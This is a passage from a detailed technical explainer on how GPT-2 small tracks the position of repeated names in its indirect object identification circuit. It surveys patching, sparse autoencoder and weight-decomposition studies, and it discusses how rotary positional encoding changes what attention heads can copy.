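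This experiment patched both groups of heads together, so it can't show how much each contributes. Knocking out each group separately provides some evidence. A knocked-out head outputs its average over sentences with three different names. When all heads outside the circuit are knocked out, the logit difference is about 3. It falls to 0.60 if the circuit's three duplicate-token heads, including the less precise L0H10, are also knocked out, and to 0.97 if its four induction heads are knocked out instead. Neither group can fully replace the other, at least without help from heads outside the circuit. However, these figures reflect everything the heads contribute, not only the position signal.

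A second test repeated both names by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second "John". The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. With two repeated names, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". If the vector there contains a pointer to the first "Mary", the name movers may receive signals to avoid both names. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences.

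Wang and colleagues also describe the circuit as an example of heads that communicate with pointers. The patching results support this description, but they don't show how the heads produce the pointer. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate-token heads copy position vectors, or whether these heads' query-key matrices detect repeats by matching token embeddings.

The induction heads are harder to explain because they would normally predict "went", but in this circuit their output helps later heads locate S1. They could copy the position vector from "went", but this would point to position 4, one token after the position the duplicate-token heads found. This might not matter if the name movers only need to distinguish "John" at position 3 from "Mary" at position 1. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal. Since they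 found no significant effect through these heads' queries, the pointer seems to matter for what the induction heads pass on rather than for how they find their target.

MLP layers may also transform the signal. Path patching recomputes the MLPs between two heads, so an effect from L0H1 could pass through distance-sensitive neurons like those Gibson describes. Knocking out the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the others together lowers it to −1.1. The model needs these layers for the task, but the knockouts don't show whether it needs them to compute position, because they also remove everything else the layers do.

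### The guess that the signal is a distance

The name-swapping experiments don't reveal what kind of position information the heads pass on, because a swap changes absolute position, distance and order together.

Wang and colleagues tested for an effect of absolute position by patching in the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences with longer prefixes but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after.

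Suppose the signal were an absolute position and the prefix were 20 tokens long, so that S1 moved from position 3 to position 23. The patched output would then direct the name movers away from position 23, which doesn't exist in the original 14-token sentence. With no useful position signal, the formula above gives a logit difference of about 1, from the token signal alone. The result of 3.57 is therefore strong evidence against absolute position, as long as the prefixes were long enough to change the position vectors substantially, but the paper doesn't give their length.

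Wang and colleagues expect that most of the position signal concerns the relative position of S1 and S2, and they point to an earlier claim by Olsson and colleagues that GPT-2 uses pointer arithmetic. But they present their view as a guess, writing that "we do not have a complete answer", and call the question one of the most interesting directions for further work. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author, later described the signal as a relative pointer computed from the difference between the two positions, but added that "our evidence for this claim is quite small".

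The prefix test can't show that the signal depends on the distance between S1 and S2, because a longer prefix also preserves the order of the names and the 10-token distance from S1 to END. According to a later account, the signal depends on which side of "and" S1 is on, not on distance.

A distance of 6 also isn't enough for the name movers, which act at END and would need the position it is measured from. A fixed correction wouldn't work, because the number of tokens between S2 and END varies across the test sentences. There are three in "John gave a drink to" and only one in "John said to".

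The name movers could start from the position of S2, but the S-inhibition heads can't be supplying it as an absolute position. With a 20-token prefix, S2 would be at position 29, and subtracting 6 would give 23, which is again outside the original sentence. The S-inhibition heads might instead add the distance from S1 to S2 to the distance from S2 to END and pass on the total of 10. The name movers might also get the position of S2 from other heads, which the patch left unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested neither possibility, so the distance hypothesis still doesn't explain how the name movers would use the signal.

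### Replicating the two signals

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain the inside of language models, repeated the experiment with a larger set of sentences and names. They left out the random names and obtained a similar formula:

logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × token.

The position signal is again more than twice as strong as the token signal, so this result doesn't depend on the original set of sentences.

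Mueller and colleagues appear to misdescribe one of their changes. They write that making the other name the subject of the second clause alters only the token signal, but in their own example it also moves the first copy of the repeated name, so it inverts both signals. If they had used the wrong labels in their calculation, the position coefficient would have been close to zero. It was 2.005, which suggests that the mistake affects only the description.

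Mueller and colleagues also tried to locate the two signals in separate heads. They replaced the output of each group of S-inhibition heads with its output on altered sentences, then compared the result with what the formula predicts when only one signal changes. They matched the position signal to L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, with a mean squared error of 2.45, and the token signal to L8H10, with an error of 2.82.

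This division is not well established. L7H9 alone matches the token signal slightly better than L8H10, with an error of 2.80. The comparison may also favour single heads for the token signal regardless of what they contain, because inverting the token should change the logit difference by only about 1.5, and patching one head usually has a small effect. Inverting the position should change it by about 4, which is easier to achieve by patching several heads.

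A method that learns directions within the heads' output did better, with errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the token. Both correspond to a typical error of about 1.5 in the logit difference, which is much smaller than the effect of inverting the position but about as large as the effect of inverting the token. Some of this error may come from variation between sentences, because the formula predicts the same value for all of them.

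### Controlling the signal directly

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that L8H10 also carries position information. They split each head's output-value matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. The S-inhibition heads influence the name mover L9H9 mostly through one or two components each. For most of these heads, removing the component most closely connected to the name mover reduced L9H9's preference for attending to "Mary" over S1 by 7–14%.

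Merullo and colleagues then replaced the output of L8H10 with a vector along the direction that one of its components writes, varying only the vector's sign and size. Whatever the names were, L9H9 avoided the first one in the sentence at one end of the range and the second at the other. The researchers tested this on 200 sentences, half with the repeated name first and half with it second.

This is strong evidence for a position signal that doesn't depend on the name, because the vector came from the head's weights and not from any sentence. It is also evidence against treating L8H10 as the token head. The head may carry both position and token signals, in different components.

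Directions that change a model's output when patched don't always play a role in its normal behaviour. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues patched their components between sentences with small differences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference but switched the predicted name in only 35% of cases. They compare this with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), where a direction optimised for the same task removed 111.5% of the logit difference and switched the name in 45.1% of cases. The components Merullo and colleagues found therefore carry much of the signal, even though they came from the weights and weren't trained to change the answer.

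*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the main S-inhibition signal as an instruction to ignore either the first or the second name. It cites Wang and colleagues' appendix, although that appendix favours an explanation based on distance. Mueller and colleagues also treat position as either first or second. This description is a convenient summary of what the signal does when there are only two names to choose from, but it doesn't show that the model represents their order.

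Longer lists give the signal more than two possible targets. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing object. Varying a single component mostly moved the name mover's attention to the first or last object. Varying three components together could direct it to the objects in between, and each place in the list corresponded to a different region of the three-dimensional space. These regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects.

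Setting the three components to the region for the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The signal can therefore specify positions beyond first and second. An object's place in the list largely determines how far into the text it appears, so the regions could represent either list order or approximate position in the text.

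### What the weights show about the duplicate-token heads

The same analysis found that L3H0, one of the two main duplicate-token heads, communicates with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components. Adding vectors in the two-dimensional space spanned by these components at either of the first two names, just before the S-inhibition heads, also changed which name L9H9 avoided. This shows that the vectors can control the later choice, but it doesn't show what L3H0 normally copies from S1 to S2.

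Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, studied the same connections with a different method. They trained a decomposition of all 72 main weight matrices in GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components per matrix, and gave it no information about the circuit. One component of L3H0 responds to repeated names and tokens, and one component of L5H5 is related to induction. Both are among the strongest inputs to two components in the values of L8H6 that respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones.

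This supports the route from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values, using weights instead of patched activations. It is weaker evidence about what the signal contains. A component that responds to repeated names could indicate only that a name has occurred before, while a pointer must also distinguish between possible locations of the earlier copy. Cao and colleagues don't report whether these components' output changes with the position of S1.

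They also removed a pair of components from L8H6's query and key matrices, which greatly reduced its attention to S2. This helps explain how the head finds the second "John", a question Wang and colleagues had left open. It doesn't explain what information about S1 the head gets there.

### Solving the task without this circuit

A model can solve a simplified version of the task without a long chain of heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small models without MLP layers on short sequences. Each sequence had a start marker, two names, a repeat of one name, and a marker at which the model had to predict the other name. The task used only six names, which allowed 60 possible sequences.

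A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Its first head mainly raises the scores of both names, and its second mainly raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. For example, if the first head adds 1 to both scores, and the second adds 1 to the right name's score and subtracts 1 from the wrong one's, the right name scores 2 and the wrong one 0. Both heads are in the same layer, so neither can read a pointer the other has written.

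Without position vectors, the same two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, keys or values in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. GPT-2 small's circuit also depends on values and queries. The S-inhibition heads read from S2 through their values, and the name movers read from the S-inhibition heads through their queries.

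The resemblance is limited, because the small models' inputs all have the same fixed layout. The repeated name is always at position 3, and its first copy is either the first name, at position 1 and distance 2, or the second name, at position 2 and distance 1. Position, distance and name order would therefore work equally well as signals, and the task doesn't favor any of them. GPT-2 small was trained on ordinary text, where repeated names occur at many positions and distances, which may be why it developed a more complicated circuit.

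## Whether that signal encodes distance, order or side of "and"

Wang and colleagues' experiments can't show which kind of position signal GPT-2 small uses in these sentences. Swapping the names changes their order, the distance between the two copies of "John", and which side of "and" the first "John" is on, while adding a longer prefix changes none of these.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) argue that the signal encodes the side of "and". They formed this hypothesis by splitting the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into simpler parts, then tested it by patching.

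### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector a as a sum of a few directions:

f = ReLU(W (a − b) + c)

â = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each d_i is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and f_i is how strongly it is active. Training chooses the directions, along with W, b and c, to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …).

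The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most features are 0 for any given token. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using ordinary web text. Each autoencoder's input is the concatenated outputs of the layer's 12 heads, 768 numbers in all. The one for layer 5 has 49,152 features, about 20 of which are active on a typical token.

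They then checked whether the model could still do the indirect object task when these reconstructions replaced the real outputs. The logit difference stayed about the same for layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8. The method therefore suits the induction heads in layers 5 and 6 but is much less reliable for the duplicate-token head L0H1 and the S-inhibition heads.

### The features that matter at the second "John"

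To find the important features in layer 5, Kissane and colleagues set each one to zero at S2 and measured the change in the logit difference. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but zeroing only three of them lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. The part of the vector that the autoencoder did not reconstruct had little effect. Patching only the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the same three features.

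Two of them, 7515 and 27535, matter most when the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary … John". Kissane and colleagues examined the texts that activate these two features and interpret both as marking a repeated token whose earlier copy came before "and". Feature 44256 matters when the repeated name comes second, and marks a repeated token whose earlier copy came after "and". In layer 6, the most important features again mark an earlier copy before "and", and one of them is specific to names.

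Layer 3, which contains the duplicate-token head L3H0, has a similar feature. According to Kissane and colleagues' label, "and" or "or" followed the earlier copy, but in their examples the earlier copy comes right after the conjunction, as in "or satellite TV provider". Most of these examples are not pairs of names, so "second name" would describe the feature poorly. The feature also responds after "&", which suggests that it tracks conjunctions in general.

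The features for "before 'and'" may have a simple source. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", an induction head at the second "John" attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and", and would normally copy it. In the original order, "When Mary and John went to the store, John", it would copy "went" instead. Later heads could tell the two orders apart by whether the induction heads have copied "and", without calculating position. This would also explain how heads that point one token past S1 can help to locate it, which Wang and colleagues left open. Kissane and colleagues did not test this explanation.

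Feature 44256 needs a different mechanism, because "and" comes before the earlier copy of the name. A previous-token head could record at the first "John" that the preceding token was "and", and a duplicate-token head could move that information to S2. For an induction head to move it instead, a second previous-token head would first have to carry it from "John" to "went". GPT-2 small has previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4, so this is possible but takes more steps.

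Labels based on activating texts can mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed at this task. The strongest was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3% of those prompts, compared with 7.5% of the others. Removing the feature did not help, and accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated new prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature was strongest each time. This audit did not examine the position signal. The evidence for Kissane and colleagues' features is stronger, because removing them did change the result and the next tests did not use the autoencoders.

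### Changing everything except "and", then only "and"

Kissane and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts and copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 into the original prompts. The altered prompts differed in three ways:

- random names replaced both names;
- extra text such as "It was a nice day" came before the sentence;
- extra text separated S1 from S2.

These changes disrupt the name, the absolute position and the distance, but the repeated name stays on the same side of "and". The patched model kept 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting the same outputs to zero:

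recovered = (L_patched − L_zeroed) / (L_clean − L_zeroed),

where L is the average logit difference. Suppose L is 3.5 normally and 0.5 with the outputs set to zero. Recovering 93% then means a logit difference of 3.3.

This is strong evidence that these outputs don't mainly encode distance. If they encoded the distance back to the name that later heads should avoid, adding ten words between the copies would have changed it from 6 tokens to 16, which matches nothing in the original sentence. But the extra text doesn't change the order of the names, so an order label would also have survived.

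To test for an order label, they changed only "and" to "alongside". The names, their order and the distance all stayed the same, yet the patch recovered only 43%. Five other replacements gave similar results:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

If the signal were only a label meaning "second name in the sentence", computed independently of "and", recovery should have been nearly 100% every time. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the test rules out this alternative. The test does show that such a label can't be the whole signal, but it leaves two questions open.

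One open question is what the surviving 29–68% consists of. It probably isn't distance, because disrupting the distance together with the names and absolute positions caused only a 7% loss. It could be a weaker order label, or the "and" features could respond partially to similar words. It could also be information unrelated to position, because setting two layers' outputs to zero removes everything they contribute, including the information that "John" has occurred before. In the illustration above, a patch that kept this information but had no position signal might give a logit difference of 1.8, or 43% recovery. Patching the same layers from prompts with the names swapped would have given a more useful baseline, since it shows the effect of a reversed position signal.

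Replacing "and" also changes the sentence's structure. "When Mary including John went to the store" isn't grammatical, and "When Mary, John went to the store" no longer presents the two as a pair. A model that labels John as the second member of a pair has to detect the pair first, usually from "and", so the label would encode order but still depend on "and".

The table below compares the published test results with those expected from each signal alone. The tests in the first two rows patch the S-inhibition heads at END, and those in the last two patch layers 5 and 6 at S2.

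| Change in the patched prompt | Distance | Order of names | Side of "and" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prefix | no loss | no loss | no loss | no loss |
| Names swapped | reversal | reversal | reversal | reversal |
| New names, prefix and words between copies | large loss | little loss | little loss | 93% recovered |
| "and" replaced | no loss | no loss | large loss | 29–68% recovered |

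The tests show that the signal depends on the word "and". They don't fully distinguish whether it encodes "after 'and'" or "second name", because no row changes the order of the names while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and".

### What a reader at END can do with each signal

If the signal encodes distance, "6 back" at S2 has to become "10 back" at END. The distance from S2 to END varies between sentences, so the model would have to add it each time.

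How hard this is depends on the code. If the model stores a distance as an angle, with w per token, the addition requires

cos 10w = cos 6w cos 4w − sin 6w sin 4w.

Each term multiplies two quantities that vary between sentences. A head's output matrix has fixed weights, so it can rotate a signal by a fixed number of tokens, such as four, but not by a number that changes with the sentence. If distances lie along a line instead, the model can add 6 and 4, but a query still couldn't pick out position 3, for the same reason it couldn't with position vectors on a line.

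An MLP layer could approximate the product. Only the layer 8 MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads in layer 8 and the name movers in layer 9. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* tested this MLP by patching its whole activation at END between prompts with the names in opposite orders. If the MLP produced the final pointer, the patch should have pushed the model towards the wrong name, but the logit difference rose by 8%. This MLP therefore seems unlikely to do the conversion, though the layer 7 MLP could still convert the output of the layer 7 heads.

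Labels such as "second name" or "after 'and'" are equally true at S2 and at END, so they need no conversion. The name mover only needs a matching label in its keys. Kissane and colleagues found evidence of this by tracing one path from layer 5, through the S-inhibition head L8H6, to the name mover L9H9. They split the query and the key into autoencoder features, which gives a table of how much each pair of query and key features raises or lowers the attention score.

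For attention to the second name, the largest entries came from four query features that mark the side of "and" and two key features that are active on names after "and". These eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the entries over 100 prompts. Their effect depends on the order of the names:

- In "Mary and John … John", the query lowers attention to the name after "and", which is "John".
- In "John and Mary … Mary" as the answer, with "John" repeated, the query raises attention to the name after "and", which is "Mary".

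The S-inhibition heads therefore sometimes promote the right name instead of suppressing the wrong one. This result is evidence that the signal encodes a label rather than a distance. It doesn't show whether the label is the name's order or its side of "and", because the name after "and" was always the second name.

### A direction with two values

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that carries the signal, with one value for each order of the names. This method trains a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as if the names were in the other order.

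Such a search can find a direction that the model does not use. The paper demonstrates this subspace illusion with a network that has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2 h_2 + h_3.

The network outputs its input x through h_3. The output doesn't depend on h_1, and h_2 is 0 for every input. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between h_1 and h_2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The patch changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output, 2h_2 + h_3, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, but only because the patch uses the difference in h_1 to make h_2 nonzero. Without the patch, the network doesn't use this direction to carry the input to the output.

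The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The researchers searched the layer 8 MLP at END and found a direction that lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

The result was much more convincing in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching along a trained direction there lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, so on average the wrong name had the higher logit. Keeping only the part of that direction that the name movers' queries can read still lowered it by 127.5%. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution along this direction differed between the two name orders. This is good evidence that they write a position signal there that the name movers can use directly.

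The direction has two values here because the task has two answers, so this is not evidence that the signal is an order label. The two cases in the search differ in distance and side of "and" as well as in order. In the main dataset, the names were always the third and fifth tokens, so absolute position could also have produced two clusters, although the paper reports that its results also hold when the names move.

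Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) extended the two-valued description in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They wrote each activation as an average plus three vectors, for the repeated name, the other name and the order of the names. The order vector is the average activation over all prompts with that order, minus the overall average. To change the order, they subtracted the vector for the original order and added the vector for the new one. More than 80% of the time, edits in the main parts of the circuit led the model to predict the same token as it did with the real replacement activation. Other ways of describing the prompts worked no better.

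A single vector for each order is therefore enough to control most predictions. This isn't evidence against the signal encoding distance, because the prompts didn't vary distance separately from order. Both sets of labels come from the original task, where order and side of "and" always change together.

The same work shows that an autoencoder can find few features for something that affects the model's answer. In the queries of the name mover L10H0, both names affect the answer about equally, but the vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer. The autoencoders found many features for the indirect object and few for the repeated name, which Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. An autoencoder could miss a weak distance signal next to a strong "and" signal in the same way. With autoencoders trained on general text, they often had to change 32 or more features before an edit had a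 clear effect, so the three features in layer 5 may not be the whole signal.

### The best case for each signal

The argument for distance is strongest at the start of the model. Neurons in the first layer appear to respond to the distance between duplicates, and distance can be used in any text, whether or not it contains "and". In their main test, Kissane and colleagues patched only layers 5 and 6, so the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 still passed on the original distance. The 93% therefore measures what the later layers contribute, and the duplicate-token heads remain largely untested.

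Even so, the model may compute the distance without using it to choose a name. It could also use distance only as an intermediate step. At S2, for example, it could compare the distances to both names, label "John" as the nearer one, and pass on that label. Extra words between the clauses would lengthen both distances equally and leave the label unchanged. The signal that reaches END would then encode order, even though the model calculated it from distances.

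Order has the advantage of extending to longer lists. Merullo and colleagues could steer a name mover to objects in the middle of a list, which a label with only two values, before or after "and", couldn't specify. So the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers can carry more than the side of "and". It may not do so in a sentence with two names, though, and the loss when "alongside" replaces "and" is hard to explain if the connection carries only order.

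For sentences of this kind, the best direct evidence suggests that the signal encodes which side of "and" a name is on. The features that matter most in layers 3, 5 and 6 all involve conjunctions, changing only "and" removes much of the effect, and the keys of a name mover contain a matching label. The model could also produce the signal with heads it already has. The main weakness is that when "and" joins two names, the first is always before it and the second after it, so side always matches order.

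### An experiment that separates them

Separating the three signals requires sentences in which they vary independently. The eight sentences below cover every combination, and each ends with "gave a drink to". "Distance" is the number of tokens between the two copies of "John", counting each word or comma as one token.

| First "John" | Distance 6 | Distance 8 |
|---|---|---|
| second name, after "and" | When Mary and John went to the store, John | When Mary and John went to the big old store, John |
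| first name, before "and" | When John and Mary were out, John | When John and Mary went to the store, John |
| first name, after "and" | When she and John met Mary in town, John | When she and John met Mary at the big store, John |
| second name, before "and" | When Mary met John and me in town, John | When Mary met John and me at the big store, John |

The experimenter would save the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John" in each sentence and patch them into the sentence at the top left. If the signal encodes distance, every patch from the right-hand column should make the model prefer "John". If it encodes order, patches from the two middle rows should. If it encodes the side of "and", patches from the second and fourth rows should.

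The signals may also work together, so the results should go into a formula:

logit difference = c + a × distance + b × order + s × side.

Each variable is 1 if the patched sentence matches the original in that respect and −1 if it doesn't. Because the design is balanced, each coefficient is half the difference between two averages. If the four sentences with "John" after "and" gave an average of 3 and the other four an average of −1, s would be 2.

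Patching the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads separately would show whether one group carries distance and the other carries the side of "and". The experiment should use many names and the same object throughout, since Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results show that one object can cause most of the errors.

The pronouns may be a problem, because a model that counts people instead of names would treat John as second in "she and John". A sentence such as "When work and John kept Mary in town, John" avoids this. The variation "When Mary and her friend John went to the store, John" keeps John second in the pair but separates the name from "and". It would show whether the signal depends on the neighbouring word or on the structure of the phrase.

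None of the works cited here varies distance, order and side of "and" independently. Kissane and colleagues come closest, and their tests lack only the sentences in the last two rows.

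## Relative position in models with rotary encoding

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token, but few newer language models do. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al., 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use rotary encoding. In these models, the earlier "John" has no position vector for a head to copy.

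### Why only the offset matters

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as a point in a plane. Let q be one pair from the query at position m, and k the matching pair from the key at position n. Rotary encoding turns q by the angle mθ and k by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. If R(a) is a rotation by the angle a, the pair adds this to the attention score:

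(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k.

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it, so the two angles combine into nθ − mθ. The combined rotation from the second "John" at position 9 to the first at position 3 is −6θ. Adding a prefix of 1,000 tokens would change the positions to 1009 and 1003 but leave the rotation at −6θ.

Each pair has its own angle per token, or frequency. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the standard choice for pair c in a head of dimension d:

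θ_c = 10000^(−2(c − 1)/d).

The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57°) per token and the slowest by about 0.0001 radians.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues rewrite the score using the length and angle of each pair. If q has the angle φ_q and k the angle φ_k before rotation, and the key is s = m − n tokens back, the pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(sθ − (φ_k − φ_q)).

This is largest when sθ equals φ_k − φ_q, so the angle between the query and key determines the distance at which it is largest. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at that distance.

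With rotary encoding, attention tends to fade with distance if the query and key start out aligned. If they don't, the score can rise with distance, and for random queries and keys the average score is zero at every distance. The proof contradicts a common belief that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance.

### A previous-token head from rotations

To build a previous-token head, we can give every token the same query and the same key, with the key's angle ahead of the query's by θ. The score for a token s positions back is then cos(θ(s − 1)), which peaks at s = 1.

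At 1 radian per token, the previous token scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.54. But a full turn takes 6.28 tokens, so the token seven places back scores 0.96. As with position vectors on a circle, adding more frequencies solves this problem. The table uses the frequencies of Gemma 7B, a Google model with 128 per head. The ten fastest run from 1 to 0.52 radians per token.

| Tokens back | 1 radian per token | Sum of Gemma's ten fastest | 0.01 radians per token |
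|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.540 | 7.3 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 10.0 | 1.00000 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 7.3 | 0.99995 |
| 7 | 0.960 | −2.0 | 0.99820 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.6 | 0.90475 |

A slow pair is almost useless for this purpose. At 0.01 radians per token, the scores of neighbours differ by only 0.00005.

Barbero and colleagues prove that, for texts up to any fixed length, this construction can put nearly all of a head's attention on the previous token. A single head with no position encoding can't do this. If a text consists of a start marker followed by the same token twice, both copies have the same key, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. Several layers together can overcome this limitation by using the causal mask.

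Slow pairs are better for matching content. At 0.01 radians per token, a match six tokens back keeps 99.8% of its score. An induction head that looks for the tag "the token before me was John" needs slow pairs because it has to find the tag at any distance. Key composition therefore still works in a rotary model. A previous-token head can find its target with fast pairs and write the tag, which an induction head can then match with slow pairs.

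GPT-2's heads can ignore position altogether if their query and key matrices discard the position vectors. In a rotary head, the rotation comes after those matrices, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out, so they can't remove the effect of position. The head can only reduce that effect by putting content in the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly.

### What a head can copy instead of an address

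At the first layer of a rotary model, the vector at the first "John" is just the embedding t_John. Suppose a duplicate-token head at the second "John" gives the earlier copy a weight of w and the current one 1 − w. Values aren't rotated, so its output is

W_O W_V (w t_John + (1 − w) t_John) = W_O W_V t_John.

A first-layer rotary head that attends only to copies of the current token gives later layers no information about where the earlier copy is, or whether there is one. Its output would be the same if "John" had appeared only once. In GPT-2, the output would differ because the two copies have different position vectors.

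To signal a repeat, the head has to exclude the current token and, when there is no earlier copy, attend to something else, such as a start marker. In the example sentence, a single fast pair can't exclude the current token without also suppressing the earlier "John", 6 tokens back. At 1 radian per token, a pair that lowers the score at distance 0 lowers it almost as much at distance 6, because cos 6 is 0.96. A second pair at 0.5 radians per token would distinguish the two distances, because cos 3 is −0.99.

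Such a head could also pass on the distance between the copies. In the equations in *Translution*, position affects a layer's output only through the attention weights, which can vary with distance. Suppose an earlier copy s tokens back scores 10 cos(0.01s), the start marker scores 8, and other tokens receive almost no attention. The copy then gets a weight of 0.88 at a distance of 6, 0.56 at 60 and 0.07 at 100. A later MLP layer could estimate the distance from the amount of "John" in the head's output, although a weaker match could produce the same amount.

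Later layers could also copy an address if earlier layers had rebuilt it from the causal mask. But the rotation would still interfere with pointer arithmetic, because it also applies to the queries and keys that contain these addresses. In a pair of dimensions that rotates quickly, the match between a copied address and its target would depend on the distance between the two tokens. The model would have to compare addresses in slowly rotating pairs, as it does with content.

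Rotary encoding makes a stored distance easier to use than a stored address, whereas GPT-2 supplies addresses from the start. If the vector at the second "John" represented the distance of 6 as an angle, the query could set φ_k − φ_q to 6θ. The score would then be cos(θ(s − 6)), which peaks six tokens back, at the first "John". As in GPT-2, a head at END would also need the distance from END to the second "John".

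### How trained models use the frequencies

Barbero and colleagues measured which frequencies Gemma 7B uses. They ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged the length of each pair in the queries and keys over the 16 heads of each layer. The product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can add to the score, but a long pair can still contribute little if its query and key parts are nearly perpendicular.

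In every layer, the longest pairs were among the slowest. Most fast pairs were short, except for some in the first and last layers. The values, which aren't rotated, showed no such pattern. The results were similar for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also favours slow pairs, although its frequency formula uses a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000. In both models, the heavily used band starts at a few ten-thousandths of a radian per token. Raising the base may therefore help by giving the model more pairs slow enough for content.

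Heads 5 and 8 in Gemma's first layer stand out for using the fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. Barbero and colleagues compared these heads with their own construction by calculating the highest score each head could reach if its query and key were perfectly aligned. Head 5 typically reached 70–80% of this limit, and head 8 reached 18–45%.

They describe Gemma's solution as strikingly similar to their construction, which seems fair for head 5 but less so for head 8. Head 8 is still very selective. In all seven cases they list, the previous token scored at least 10 higher than the current one, so it gets more than 20,000 times as much attention.

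Another head combines content and position, attending to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. Fast pairs pick out the previous token, while a slow pair, rotating at about 0.0002 radians per token, separates the marker from everything else. After division by √256 = 16, the slow pair adds about 1.6 to the marker's score and subtracts about 5.3 from the scores of ordinary tokens. A rotary duplicate-token head could similarly default to the start marker when there is no earlier copy.

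Even a slowly rotating pair turns far enough in a long text to lower the attention score. At this head's frequency, an aligned query and key keep 98% of their score when they are 1,000 tokens apart. At 8,000 tokens, roughly Gemma's maximum, the angle between them reaches 1.64 radians and the score falls to about zero. An induction head that relied on this pair would miss a repeat that far back. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with only one frequency can't reliably attend to a token by its content in an arbitrarily long text.

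They therefore tried leaving some pairs unrotated. They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch on two datasets, Wikipedia articles and written instructions, and measured perplexity:

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated did no harm and may have helped slightly. The model could also do without rotation in the fastest quarter, which is more surprising because Gemma 7B's previous-token head uses those pairs. But the fastest remaining pair still turns by 0.1 radians per token. If a previous-token head multiplied this pair's scores by about 460, the previous token would get ten times the weight of each of its neighbours. The causal mask could also help. These small differences in perplexity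 also don't show whether the models became better or worse at handling repeated tokens.

A layer with no rotation would match a tag equally well at any distance. A previous-token head in that layer would need position information from earlier layers.

### Separating content from position

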